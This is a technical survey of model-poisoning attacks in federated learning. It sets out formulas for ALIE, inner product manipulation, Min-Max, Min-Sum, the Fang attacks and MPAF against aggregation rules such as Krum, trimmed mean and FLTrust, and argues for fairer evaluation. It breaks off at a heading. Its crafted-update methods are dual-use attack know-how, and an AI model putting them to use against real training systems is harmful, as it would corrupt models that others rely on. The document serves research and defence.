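# Comparing model-poisoning attacks fairly across aggregation rules in federated learning

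## Federated learning, aggregation rules and how an attack's damage is measured

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. A central server sends the current model to a set of clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client uses its own data to compute a change to the model and sends back only that change, called the client update. The server then combines the updates with a function, the aggregation rule ("rule" for short), to produce a new model. Google trains next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard this way. Because the server never sees the data, it cannot directly tell an honest update from a false one. In a model-poisoning attack, clients under an attacker's control send crafted updates instead of honest ones. This report covers untargeted attacks, which aim to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. Backdoor attacks,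 which cause errors only on inputs that carry a trigger, need other measures of success.

Published results on which attack is strongest are hard to combine, as two recent papers show. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, introduced PoisonedFL, which pushes the model in the same random direction round after round. They reported that it outperformed seven earlier attacks on eight defences. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, introduced an attack in which every malicious client works alone, and reported that it outperformed six earlier attacks, including PoisonedFL.

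Only five defences appear in both papers. Xie and colleagues tested three others, and Mouri and colleagues tested four others. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, Mouri and colleagues found that PoisonedFL reduced accuracy by 38.2 percentage points when the server used the median rule, while the stronger version of XFED reduced it by 26.1. With the Clipped-Clustering rule, PoisonedFL reduced accuracy by 5.6 points and XFED by 63.2. Which attack does more damage on average therefore depends on which rules are included.

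Comparing only the aggregation rules that papers share does not help much. Xie and colleagues found that PoisonedFL raised error by at least 15.84 points across all the datasets and defences they tried, including CIFAR-10 with the Multi-Krum rule. Mouri and colleagues report 3.5 points for the same attack, dataset and rule. The two studies trained under very different conditions. Xie and colleagues had 1,200 genuine clients, and a tenth of all clients took part in each round, while Mouri and colleagues had 50 clients, who all took part in every round. "20% malicious" also has two meanings, because the percentage can be of genuine clients or of all clients. Xie and colleagues added 240 fake clients to the 1,200 genuine ones, which is 20% of the genuine clients but one-sixth of the total.

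Mouri and colleagues also ran the attack from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019), which uses knowledge of the server's aggregation rule, but they give no figure for it under six of their ten rules. Such problems are not limited to these papers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), who benchmark 15 poisoning attacks and 17 defences in *SoK*, criticise most studies for evaluating attacks and defences in isolation and with inconsistent configurations.

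### One training round

At the start of round t the server picks n of its N clients and sends them the global model θₜ, a list of d numbers, where d is often in the millions. Client i computes an update uᵢ and returns it. The server applies its rule F and moves the model:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η · F(u₁, …, uₙ)

Here η is the server's step size. An attacker who controls m of the n clients interferes only by choosing what those clients send. The ratio m/n is the malicious share.

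Clients compute updates in one of two ways, both described in *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025). Under FedSGD, a client computes the gradient of the loss at θₜ on one batch of its data and sends that gradient. The server then subtracts it, so the sign in the formula flips. Under FedAvg, a client trains its own copy of the model for several passes over its data, producing a local model θᵢ, and sends the difference θᵢ − θₜ. FedAvg needs fewer rounds and reaches higher accuracy. Many papers, including the two above, also use "FedAvg" for the aggregation rule that takes a plain average. The way of computing updates and the aggregation rule are separate choices, so a server can take the median of FedAvg updates.

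Extra local steps also change what an attacker can do. When Fang and colleagues let clients take more steps per round, the error rate under attack fell, which they attributed to the local models becoming more alike and a false one therefore being harder to disguise. Zhang and colleagues list most untargeted attacks as built on FedSGD and the Fang attack as built on FedAvg. However, Fang and colleagues used a single step per round by default, which for their aggregation rules is equivalent to sending a gradient.

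The other big difference is who takes part. In cross-silo training there are at most about a hundred clients, typically organisations, and all of them join every round (n = N). In cross-device training there are thousands to billions of phones or similar devices, and the server picks a small fraction each round, so the number of malicious clients taking part varies by chance. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, simulated this on CIFAR-10 by drawing 10 of 50 clients per round, with 10 of the 50 malicious. With these numbers, about one round in twelve would include no malicious clients. The losses caused by their attack on Krum shrank by 9.5 points, and those caused by their attack on trimmed mean shrank by 31.8. Both rules are defined below.

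The ranking of the attacks also changed. Against Krum with all clients participating, LIE ("a little is enough"), which adds a little noise to the average honest update, lowered accuracy by 9.9 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum, lowered it by 17.4 and 30.1 points. With 10 clients per round, the drops were 19.9 points for LIE, 8.7 for Min-Max and 19.7 for Min-Sum. These tests used 50 clients, far fewer than a network of phones would have. Mouri and colleagues used more, with 500 clients per round out of 50,000.

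### What each rule computes and what it throws away

The simplest rule is the mean, F = (1/n) Σ uᵢ. It discards nothing, so a single malicious client can set the result to any value if it knows or can guess the sum of the other updates.

Two rules work on each of the d coordinates separately. The median takes, for coordinate j, the middle value of u₁ⱼ, …, uₙⱼ (or the average of the middle two), and discards all the others. Trimmed mean sorts the same n values, removes the β largest and the β smallest, and averages the rest:

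Fⱼ = (1/(n − 2β)) · Σ of the n − 2β values left in coordinate j

β is usually set to m. With 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, the rule then averages the middle 30 values for each coordinate, and the clients that supply those values can differ between coordinates.

Krum looks at whole updates. In the original definition, from *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), each update gets a score

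s(i) = Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖², summed over the n − m − 2 updates uⱼ closest to uᵢ

and the server adopts the single update with the lowest score, discarding the other n − 1. Why count only the nearest neighbours and not the distance to the overall average? Because m − 1 attackers could drag the average far off with enormous updates while the last one submitted exactly that average and won. Krum closes this hole but leaves another, since malicious clients that send identical updates are all at distance zero from one another. In the 50-client case each update needs 38 neighbours, and 9 accomplices supply 9 of them for free.

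Multi-Krum keeps more of the honest clients' work by averaging k updates. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe a loop that runs Krum, sets the selected update aside and repeats on the rest, stopping while n − k is still above 2m + 2, so at most 27 of 50 updates are kept when m is 10. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) instead scores the updates once and averages the k with the lowest scores. These are different functions, because removing an update in the loop changes the scores of those that remain. Plain Krum also varies, and *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) uses a version that counts one more neighbour than the original. The differences are probably small in most runs, but an attacker who tunes an update until Krum barely selects it is tuning it to one particular version.

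An update can stay close to the others in overall distance and still hide one very large coordinate. Bulyan is the answer to that. It first selects θ ≤ n − 2m updates by repeated Krum, and then, in each coordinate, averages the γ ≤ θ − 2m values nearest the median:

Fⱼ = (1/γ) · Σ of the γ selected values nearest the median in coordinate j

The aggregation rule first discards whole updates, then discards individual values within the remaining updates. With 50 clients, 10 of them attackers, the largest permitted settings keep 30 updates after the first stage and 10 values per coordinate after the second.

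Clipping rules keep every client and limit how far each can pull. Norm clipping, also known as norm bounding, shortens any update longer than a threshold τ:

F = (1/n) Σ uᵢ · min(1, τ/‖uᵢ‖)

It discards excess length and leaves the direction alone. Centered clipping measures length from a reference point v instead of from zero:

v ← v + (1/n) Σ (uᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖uᵢ − v‖)

The server starts v at the previous round's result and repeats the step l times, each time discarding any part of an update that lies more than τ from v. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) pairs the rule with client-side momentum, where clients send a running average of their gradients, and reports good accuracy over a wide range of τ and l. That paper abbreviates centered clipping as "CC", but Mouri and colleagues use "CC" for Clipped-Clustering, so two columns headed "CC" can belong to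 different rules.

FLTrust gives the server an opinion of its own. The server keeps a small clean dataset, computes an update u₀ from it, and scores each client by the angle between the two updates:

tᵢ = max(0, cos(uᵢ, u₀)), F = Σ tᵢ · (‖u₀‖/‖uᵢ‖) · uᵢ / Σ tᵢ

It discards every update that points more than 90 degrees away from u₀ and rescales the rest to the length of u₀, so an attacker gains nothing by making an update larger.

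DnC ("divide and conquer"), the defence that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed alongside their attacks, looks for the direction in which the updates disagree most. The server draws a random subset of coordinates, subtracts the mean μ, and finds the direction v of greatest variance (the top right singular vector of the centred updates). It scores each update on the sampled coordinates by

sᵢ = ⟨uᵢ − μ, v⟩²

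and marks the c·m highest scores for removal, where c is a constant. After several such draws it averages the updates that no draw marked. What it discards, then, is any update that stands far out along a direction of strong disagreement.

The rules do not ask the same of the server:

| Rule | Bound on malicious clients | Clean server dataset | Past rounds | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
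| Mean | no | no | no | none |
| Median | no | no | no | none |
| Trimmed mean | yes, to set β | no | no | none |
| Krum | yes | no | no | none |
| Multi-Krum | yes | no | no | number kept, k |
| Bulyan | yes | no | no | θ and γ |
| Norm clipping | no | no | no | threshold τ |
| Centered clipping | no | no | yes | τ and repetitions l |
| FLTrust | no | yes | no | none |
| DnC | yes | no | no | c, sample size, number of draws |

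The requirements in the first column can give some rules an advantage, because experimenters know how many clients they made malicious and usually give the rule that number. Fang and colleagues explicitly assume a hypothetical strong server that knows the true count, to get a cautious estimate of what their attack can do. A real server has to estimate the count. If it sets β in trimmed mean too low, malicious values get through. A higher β weakens the attack, but in Fang and colleagues' tests it also slightly raised the error without any attack. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) examines the same problem for Krum and other rules run with an estimated count. So if trimmed mean beats the median in a table, part of the reason may be that it was given the true count, which the median doesn't need.

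FLTrust raises a similar question. It was the only defence that largely held against XFED, but Mouri and colleagues object that a server with its own data breaks a founding principle of federated learning. Their objection is debatable, since a hundred labelled examples are not hard to get in many applications, but the data still gives FLTrust an advantage over defences without it.

### Attack impact

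Shejwalkar and Houmansadr define attack impact as the accuracy without the attack minus the accuracy under it, with everything else unchanged:

attack impact = A − A*

The unit is percentage points. Many papers report only A*, or the error rate under attack, and this misleads as soon as the rules themselves differ in accuracy. Here is LIE on CIFAR-10, with a fifth of the clients malicious and an attacker who sees the honest updates but does not know the rule, in Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's figures (the accuracy under attack follows by subtraction):

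| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under LIE | Attack impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 43.6 | 9.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 47.1 | 20.5 |

LIE reduced Multi-Krum's accuracy by twice as much as Krum's, although Krum's accuracy under attack is slightly lower. Krum's accuracy is low even without an attack because it discards 49 of 50 updates in every round. Someone choosing a rule for a real system would still be right to prefer Multi-Krum for its higher accuracy under attack (47.1%). Attack impact measures how much accuracy an attack removes. For a single rule under fixed conditions, it ranks attacks in the same order as accuracy under attack does, but the two rankings can differ when they cover several rules.

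Error rates are easy to convert to attack impact if the paper also gives the error without an attack, since each point of error gained is a point of accuracy lost. Relative figures need more care. Fang and colleagues describe a rise in error from 0.12 to 0.15 as a 25% increase, which is an attack impact of 3 points. Papers also differ in whether they use the accuracy from the best round or an average over the last few rounds.

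The maximum attack impact depends on the rule. With ten equally common classes, random guessing is right 10% of the time, so no attack can be expected to take much more than 43.5 points from Krum in the example above, or 57.6 from Multi-Krum. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack tailored to Krum took 43.6 points, which reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, yet it would look middling beside a 50-point loss elsewhere. Attack impact can also be negative. On a dataset of shopping records, LIE raised Krum's accuracy by 15.8 points, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute to the small noise acting as a regulariser and so reducing overfitting.

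Chance also affects the measured damage. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr averaged three training runs per figure, and in one case their Min-Max attack did 3.9 points more damage when the attacker knew less. They attribute this to randomness in the starting model and in how the data was split among clients. Fang and colleagues, working on different tasks, averaged 50 runs and found very little variance. With three runs, a gap as small as LIE's 0.2-point lead over Min-Sum against Krum is best treated as a tie.

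## Which aggregation rules each attack is defined for

Papers often don't distinguish between whether an attack can be computed when the server runs a certain rule, whether it was designed for that rule, and whether it was tested against it. For example, anybody can send random noise to a server that runs Krum, but random noise isn't designed for Krum. The attacks below are ordered roughly from those that ignore the rule to those that need it. In the formulas, ū is the mean of the honest updates that the attacker knows, σ is the vector of their coordinate-wise standard deviations, and u* is the crafted update.

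### Gaussian noise and sign flipping

Two different attacks are called Gaussian noise. Zhang and colleagues draw every coordinate of u* from a normal distribution around zero, which requires no knowledge of other clients. Fang and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the clients' real values in each coordinate and draw from that, which requires everyone's updates and produces an update much closer to an honest one. Fang and colleagues included their version to show that crafting updates at random achieves little. With logistic regression on MNIST handwritten digits, it lowered Krum's error rate from 0.14 to 0.13. The largest rise in error rate in their tests was 0.08, for trimmed mean on a set of tissue images.

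Sign flipping reverses the client's own honest update u and may stretch it:

u* = −λu

A malicious client needs only its own data to compute either attack, and both can be computed against every rule. According to Zhang and colleagues, Krum, Multi-Krum and the median counter both attacks effectively. The attacks therefore work best as a minimum standard, since a rule that fails against sign flipping has a serious problem.

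### A Little Is Enough

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, noticed that robust rules look for large deviations, and designed an attack that makes a small change to every coordinate instead. This is ALIE, the attack that appeared above as LIE:

u* = ū + z·σ

The number z comes from an analysis of trimmed mean, which keeps values near the middle, so the attacker wants the crafted value to be the median of each coordinate. With m malicious clients out of n, this requires s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m honest clients whose values lie further out than the crafted value. If honest values follow a normal distribution, a standard table gives the z that has s of them beyond it.

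For ALIE, Baruch and colleagues choose the largest z for which just over s/n of a normal distribution lies beyond z, where n is the number of clients and s is the number of honest clients that must lie beyond z. With 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, s is 16 and z is 0.47. But only about 13 of the 40 honest clients would lie beyond 0.47 standard deviations, fewer than the required 16. Zhang and colleagues' formula divides s by the number of honest clients instead, which gives z = 0.25 and the required 16. Two papers can therefore both use a published ALIE formula with deviations that differ by almost a factor of two.

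The original experiments used even larger values. On MNIST, with 12 of 51 clients malicious, Baruch and colleagues set z to 1.5, although their formula gives 0.60. They had calculated 1.75 for an example with 24 malicious clients out of 50, and stayed a little below it. On CIFAR-10 they set z to 1. So even for trimmed mean, the rule behind the derivation, the attack they tested differs somewhat from the one they derived.

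They argue that the attack works against Krum because small changes in each coordinate keep the overall distance small, and against Bulyan because it combines two rules that the attack already defeats. They tested the attack on all three rules and the plain mean. Their trimmed mean averages the n − 2m values nearest the median, as the second stage of Bulyan does, but they expected similar results for the version defined above.

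With a fifth of clients malicious on CIFAR-10, Baruch and colleagues report accuracy drops of 28% for the mean, 45% for trimmed mean, 52% for Bulyan and 66% for Krum. These must be relative drops, since accuracy without an attack was only 59.6%. Krum's drop is therefore about 39 percentage points. This is not an attack impact, because they compare every rule with a single attack-free run, and some of the 39 points would probably be lost under Krum even without an attack. The mean did best because it dilutes a small shift among all the honest updates. For a server that might use the mean, they suggest giving one malicious client a different, cruder attack.

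An attacker can compute ALIE against any rule, but the reasoning used to choose z doesn't apply to every rule. It assumes that honest values are close to normally distributed, and Baruch and colleagues worked on distributed training in which all clients hold data from the same distribution. FLTrust and the clipping rules don't use a median, so making the crafted value the median has no special effect on them. A weak result for ALIE against FLTrust therefore shows only that one particular z did poorly, and other small, coordinated changes might do better.

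Papers also disagree about what information ALIE needs. Baruch and colleagues say it needs only the malicious clients' own data, provided that these clients are representative. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr write that it assumes complete knowledge of the honest updates, and Zhang and colleagues also class it as relying on other clients' information. The original description seems right, since the attacker can use estimates of ū and σ. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own tests against trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, ALIE lowered accuracy by 22.8 points with the honest updates and 19.4 without them.

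### Inner product manipulation

A training step lowers the loss only if it points roughly the right way. In mathematical terms, the inner product of the server's result and the true gradient (the sum of their products, coordinate by coordinate) must not be negative. The guarantees for Krum and the median limit how far the result can lie from the honest mean, which is a different condition. Late in training the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise in the clients' gradients remains, so a result can be close to the honest mean and still point backwards. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, exploit this with an attack that sends a reversed copy of the mean:

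u* = −ε·ū

The formula is the same for every aggregation rule, but a good choice of ε depends on the rule. Against the median, ε should be large so that the crafted values lie beyond all the honest ones. For example, if three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and two malicious ones send −4 and −2, the median is −0.1, although the honest mean is +0.1.

Krum would reject values that far away, so ε must be small here. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta give an example with six honest values, 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5 (mean 0.217), and three malicious clients that all send −0.1. Krum scores each value by the sum of its squared distances to its four nearest neighbours and selects the value with the lowest score. The crafted values score 0.0244 and the lowest honest score is 0.0304, so Krum selects −0.1. By the same arithmetic, the attack succeeds for any ε between about 0.18 and 1. If ε is smaller,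 Krum selects the honest value 0, and if it is larger, the crafted values are too far from their honest neighbours to be selected.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients agreed with this. Krum failed when ε was 1 or less and withstood the attack when ε was 10. This also explains why Krum had looked safe in the original Krum paper's tests against a similar attack, where the attacker sent a greatly scaled-up reversed gradient. In the new tests, 12 of the 25 clients were malicious for the median and 11 for Krum, far more than the 20% commonly used in later papers. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta tested no other robust rule, though they suspected that Bulyan shares Krum's weakness because it builds on Krum.

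Later papers often fix ε once for all rules. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes both ALIE and inner product manipulation as ū + ζa. For ALIE, a is the standard deviation (up to its sign) and ζ is 1. For inner product manipulation, a is −ū and ζ is 1.1, which gives −0.1·ū, or ε = 0.1. The original paper on inner product manipulation recommends an ε of about this size for Krum. This value also harmed the median in that paper's tests, but the paper recommends a large ε for the median based on its analysis.

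The attack is therefore rule-agnostic only if the attacker chooses ε without considering the rule. An attacker who uses 10 for the median and 0.5 for Krum is using knowledge of the rule. Papers also need to state the formula along with ε. Zhang and colleagues print the attack as −ε times the sum of the honest gradients, not their mean. Taken literally, with 40 honest clients and ε = 0.1, the attacker would send −4 times the mean instead of −0.1 times, which Krum would reject in the small example above.

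### Min-Max and Min-Sum

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed two attacks for an attacker who does not know the rule. Both start from the honest mean and move as far as possible in a fixed harmful direction p:

u* = ū + γp

What differs is the limit on γ. Min-Max keeps the crafted update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

maxᵢ ‖u* − uᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢⱼ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖

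Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances to the largest such sum that any honest update has:

Σᵢ ‖u* − uᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖²

The Min-Sum condition is algebraically equivalent to letting the crafted update lie as far from ū as the most distant honest update, but no farther. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr call Min-Sum the stricter of the two and use this to explain their results on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet. Min-Sum did more damage to Bulyan (44.5 points against 35.5), where staying close matters, and Min-Max did more damage to trimmed mean (41.6 against 33.5). The explanation is plausible, but Min-Sum is not always stricter. For the six honest values in the Krum example, Min-Max stops at 0 and Min-Sum goes on to −0.067.

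Neither condition includes the aggregation rule, so both attacks can be computed against any rule. However, both are designed on the assumption that the server rejects updates that lie outside the honest group. This assumption fits Krum well but not FLTrust, which compares angles and does not use the distance between clients.

The choice of direction p also depends on some knowledge of rules. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr try three directions: the reversed mean scaled to length one, the reversed signs of the mean, and the negative standard deviation. For an attacker who doesn't know the rule, they pick the direction that does best against the largest number of rules. For CIFAR-10 this was the negative standard deviation, which beat the others on every rule they compared except Krum. The rules used for this choice also appear in the main results. The attacker doesn't need to know which of those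 rules the server runs, but nobody has tuned the direction for rules outside the set.

### The Fang attacks

Fang and colleagues begin with a general objective. Let s be a list of +1s and −1s that records whether each parameter would rise or fall in this round without an attack. The attacker wants to push the new global model as far as possible against s:

maximise sᵀ(θ − θ′)

where θ is the new model without the attack and θ′ the new model with it. Solving this requires the rule, because the rule determines θ′. Fang and colleagues solved it twice, and the two solutions have little in common.

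For Krum, the attacker submits the model θₜ − λs, where θₜ is the model the server has just sent out, and looks for a large λ at which Krum still selects the submitted model. The other malicious clients send models within a distance of 0.01 of this one, so that it has close neighbours. Exact copies would make Krum more likely to select it, but a server could spot them easily.

For trimmed mean, the attacker works on each coordinate separately. If the parameter would rise without the attack, all malicious clients send values below the smallest honest value, and if it would fall, they send values above the largest. Suppose six honest clients again send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5 for one coordinate, and three malicious clients send values below zero. With β = 3, the server discards the three crafted values and the three largest honest values. It averages the remaining 0, 0.02 and 0.14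 to get 0.053, instead of the honest mean of 0.217. The exact crafted values hardly matter because they never enter the average.

Fang and colleagues use the same attack against the median, and it works the same way. The median of all nine values is 0.02, while the median of the honest six is 0.2. An attacker who cannot see the honest values estimates them from the malicious clients' own values, then sends values three to four standard deviations from the mean.

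Working against s made a large difference for these two rules. When Fang and colleagues only maximised the size of the change, trimmed mean's error rate was 0.10, slightly below its attack-free 0.12. Working against s as well raised it to 0.52. For Krum, the undirected attack did slightly better, with an error rate of 0.87 against 0.80 for the directed one.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe the Fang attack on trimmed mean as heuristic, although Fang and colleagues state that, with full knowledge, it solves their objective optimally. Both can be right, because the objective sums one round's changes over all coordinates with equal weight, and the optimal solution need not cause the greatest loss of accuracy after a thousand rounds. On CIFAR-10, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own attack on trimmed mean reduced accuracy by 45.8 points, compared with 15.8 for the Fang attack.

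#### The Krum attack against Multi-Krum and Bulyan

Many tables have a "Fang" row that covers all the rules. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's CIFAR-10 results, this row lists 21.8 points for Krum, 12.6 for Multi-Krum and 12.3 for Bulyan. Only the Krum figure comes from an attack designed for the rule being tested, because Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used the Krum objective for the other two as well.

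Fang and colleagues ran their Krum attack on Bulyan, where it raised the error rate of logistic regression on MNIST from 0.14 to 0.38. The attack can therefore be computed against Bulyan and had some success there, but they did not design it for Bulyan. The condition on λ concerns which model Krum selects and does not account for Bulyan's second stage. Multi-Krum also averages many updates, so an attacker would want as many crafted updates as possible among them, but this is not part of the Krum attack's objective.

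On Multi-Krum, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tailored attack lowered accuracy by 36.8 points and the Fang attack by 12.6. Their tests of different directions suggest that most of this gap comes from the choice of direction, and little from tailoring the attack to Multi-Krum. When the tailored attack used the reversed signs of the mean, as the Fang attack does, it lowered accuracy by only 16.3 points.

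The two papers may have run different attacks on Krum. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe the Fang attack as adding its change to the honest mean, but the original starts from the model that the server sent out. Fang and colleagues also tried starting from the honest model that Krum would have selected, and found this less effective. If the later experiments followed Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's description, the attack in the Fang row may be weaker than the original.

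### Attacks tailored to each rule

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tailored attacks use the same form as Min-Max, u* = ū + γp, and replace the limits on distance with the rule itself. The general aim is to move the server's result as far as possible from the honest mean:

maximise ‖ū − F(u*, …, u*, uₘ₊₁, …, uₙ)‖ over γ

For rules that select updates, they turn this into a simpler condition. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) calls the same attack DYN-OPT and adds versions for norm clipping and the plain mean.

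| Rule | How the attacker chooses γ |
|---|---|
| Krum | as large as possible while Krum still selects a crafted update |
| Multi-Krum | as large as possible while all m crafted updates enter the average |
| Bulyan | as for Multi-Krum |
| Trimmed mean, median | to move the result as far as possible from ū |
| DnC | as large as possible while all m crafted updates survive the filter |
| Mean | very large, in a random direction |

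The 2021 paper also covers adaptive federated averaging (AFA), which drops updates whose angle to a weighted average is unusual, and a group of defences by Fang and colleagues that test each update's effect on a validation set. The attacker uses the same method against AFA as against Multi-Krum, and sends enormous updates against the validation defences. For the other rules in that paper, the attacker must search for γ again each round.

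An attack tailored to an aggregation rule can still ignore part of that rule. The Bulyan version targets only the selection stage, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr argue that the crafted updates resemble honest ones too closely for the second stage to remove them. The attacker must craft the DnC version without knowing which coordinates the server will sample.

A tailored attack is not always the strongest. Against Bulyan on MNIST, the tailored attack reduced accuracy by 7.5 points, Min-Sum by 8.2 and ALIE by 9.2. On the shopping records, Min-Sum reduced it by 30.0 points and the tailored attack by 28.7. Each figure comes from three runs, so these gaps could be chance, but they show no advantage for tailoring. An attack's native version for a rule is the one its designers chose, and a better one may exist.

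### What the attacker knows

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr classify attackers by whether they see the honest clients' updates and whether they know the server's aggregation rule. This gives four types of attacker, and the paper's names for them are in italics.

| | Knows the rule | Does not know the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sees honest updates | *agr-updates*: Fang, tailored attacks | *updates-only*: ALIE, Min-Max, Min-Sum |
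| Does not see them | *agr-only*: Fang, tailored attacks | *agnostic*: ALIE, Min-Max, Min-Sum |

Attackers in the bottom row run the same attacks using estimates from the malicious clients' own data. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr admit that the top row is unrealistic for most deployments, but they include it to estimate the worst case and because a service provider can use it to test its own aggregation rule.

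Seeing the honest updates helps the attacker more in some cases than in others. On CIFAR-10, hiding them reduced the effect of the tailored attack on trimmed mean only from 45.8 to 45.0 points. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which every client has a different writer, hiding them reduced the effect of the tailored attack on Krum from 30.0 to 2.9 points. Krum selects a single update, so the attacker has to predict precisely what it will select.

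For fairness, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compare their tailored attacks with Fang, since both use the aggregation rule, and separately compare Min-Max and Min-Sum with ALIE, since none of these use it. If an attack that uses the rule beat one that doesn't, we couldn't tell from the results whether it had a better method or just more information.

A comparison is informative, however, when an attack that doesn't know the aggregation rule beats one that does. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr point out that at least one of Min-Max and Min-Sum beat the Fang attack in nearly all their settings. ALIE sometimes did too. It reduced trimmed mean's accuracy by 22.8 points without knowing the rule, while the Fang attack, which used the rule, reduced it by 15.8. An attacker who knows the rule can still run ALIE, so the Fang attack made poor use of that knowledge in this setting. A strict ban on comparisons between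 classes would discard this evidence, so it is enough to draw conclusions only when the attack that doesn't know the rule wins.

These experiments do not include inner product manipulation. It belongs in the right-hand column if the attacker uses one fixed value of ε, but in the left-hand column with the Fang attacks if the attacker sets ε separately for each rule. In the second case, comparing it with ALIE would be unfair to ALIE.

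### Fake, hybrid and non-colluding attackers

All four attackers control real clients with real data. Mozaffari and colleagues point out that a separate line of research assumes fake clients instead. They argue that an attacker who takes over real phones can realistically get fewer than 1% of the clients, but one who registers fake clients, for instance with phone emulators on a single computer, may account for more than 10%. They consider this realistic only for less protected systems, not for services like Gboard.

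Fake clients have no data, so their attacks must do without honest updates and even without estimates of them. MPAF, an attack by Cao and colleagues that Mozaffari and colleagues describe, uses only the global model. The attacker picks a random, useless model θ′ at the start, and in every round all the fake clients send

u* = λ(θ′ − θₜ)

with a large λ, which pulls the global model towards θ′. PoisonedFL also relies on fake clients. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr call the *agnostic* attacker the weakest possible one, but an MPAF attacker knows less still. It makes up for this with numbers. A table that gives MPAF and Min-Max the same malicious share therefore removes the main advantage of fake clients, while a table that gives MPAF more clients mixes the strength of the method with the size of the attack.

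Mozaffari and colleagues propose a hybrid attacker between these two extremes. It takes over a few real clients, trains a generative model on their data, and uses it to generate data for a large number of fake clients. The attacker can then compute realistic updates from this data and run DYN-OPT. In the scheme of four, this attacker knows the aggregation rule but does not see the honest updates, and its number of malicious clients no longer depends on how many real devices it controls. The attack also depends on the quality of the generated data. Diffusion models produced more damaging updates than an older type of image generator. Because the hybrid attack uses DYN-OPT to craft its updates, it has a native version for the same rules as DYN-OPT.

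The attackers in XFED do not cooperate, and none of them sees what the others compute or send. This rules out most of the formulas above in their usual form. ALIE, for example, needs σ, the standard deviation across clients, which a client cannot compute from its single honest update. The client could estimate σ by training on several parts of its own data, but the estimate would reflect only that client. Attacks on Krum are also weakened, because they rely on accomplices that send nearly the same update. Sign flipping and zero-centred noise work unchanged, and MPAF requires only that the clients agree on θ′ once.

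Zhang and colleagues list knowledge of the other malicious clients' updates as a separate item in their overview of attacks, and a shared table should do the same. Here too, when XFED outperforms attacks whose clients cooperate, the result counts in its favour, but a loss to such an attack would be weak evidence against its method, because XFED's own clients do not cooperate.

### Native, agnostic and empty cells

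The table below applies these distinctions to the ten rules defined earlier. N marks a native version, which the attack's original paper gave for that rule. A marks a rule-agnostic attack that an attacker can compute against the rule, although the original paper gave no specific version for it. A dash marks an empty cell. A plus sign means the original paper also tested the attack on the rule.

| Attack | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | Multi-Krum | Bulyan | Norm clipping | Centered clipping | FLTrust | DnC |
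|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, sign flipping, MPAF | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| ALIE | A+ | A | N+ | N+ | A | N+ | A | A | A | A |
| Inner product manipulation | A | N+ | A | N+ | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| Min-Max, Min-Sum | A | A+ | A+ | A+ | A+ | A+ | A | A | A | A+ |
| Fang, Krum version | – | –+ | –+ | N+ | – | –+ | – | – | – | – |
| Fang, trimmed-mean version | –+ | N+ | N+ | –+ | – | – | – | – | – | – |
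| Tailored (DYN-OPT) | N* | N+ | N+ | N+ | N+ | N+ | N* | – | – | N+ |

The two cells with an asterisk come from Mozaffari and colleagues and count as native because Houmansadr is an author of both papers. The top row has no plus signs because its attacks mostly serve as simple baselines in other people's papers. ALIE's plus sign under trimmed mean refers to the variant that averages the values nearest the median.

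Some of these decisions are open to dispute. ALIE has native cells, although its formula doesn't use the aggregation rule, because Baruch and colleagues argued specifically that it would defeat those three rules. The trimmed-mean version of the Fang attack counts as native for the median because the same mechanism applies there. It doesn't count as native for the mean, although Fang and colleagues used it to raise the mean's error rate from 0.10 to 0.69, because the mean discards nothing and an attack designed for it would not stay close to the honest values.

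The cells marked "–+" are the most likely to mislead. They look complete in a results table because they have published numbers, but each number comes from an attack designed for a different aggregation rule.

None of the attacks in the table was defined for centered clipping or FLTrust. If these two rules look robust against this set of attacks, that may be part of the reason.

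## What to do when an attack has no version for a rule

Suppose an experimenter wants to run the Fang attack on a server that uses FLTrust, but the attack has no version for that rule. The experimenter can leave that cell of the results table empty, run the version for Krum or trimmed mean, run a rule-agnostic attack, or derive a new version for FLTrust. The last three options measure different things, and a reader can't tell from the number in the table which one was used.

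### Leaving the cell empty

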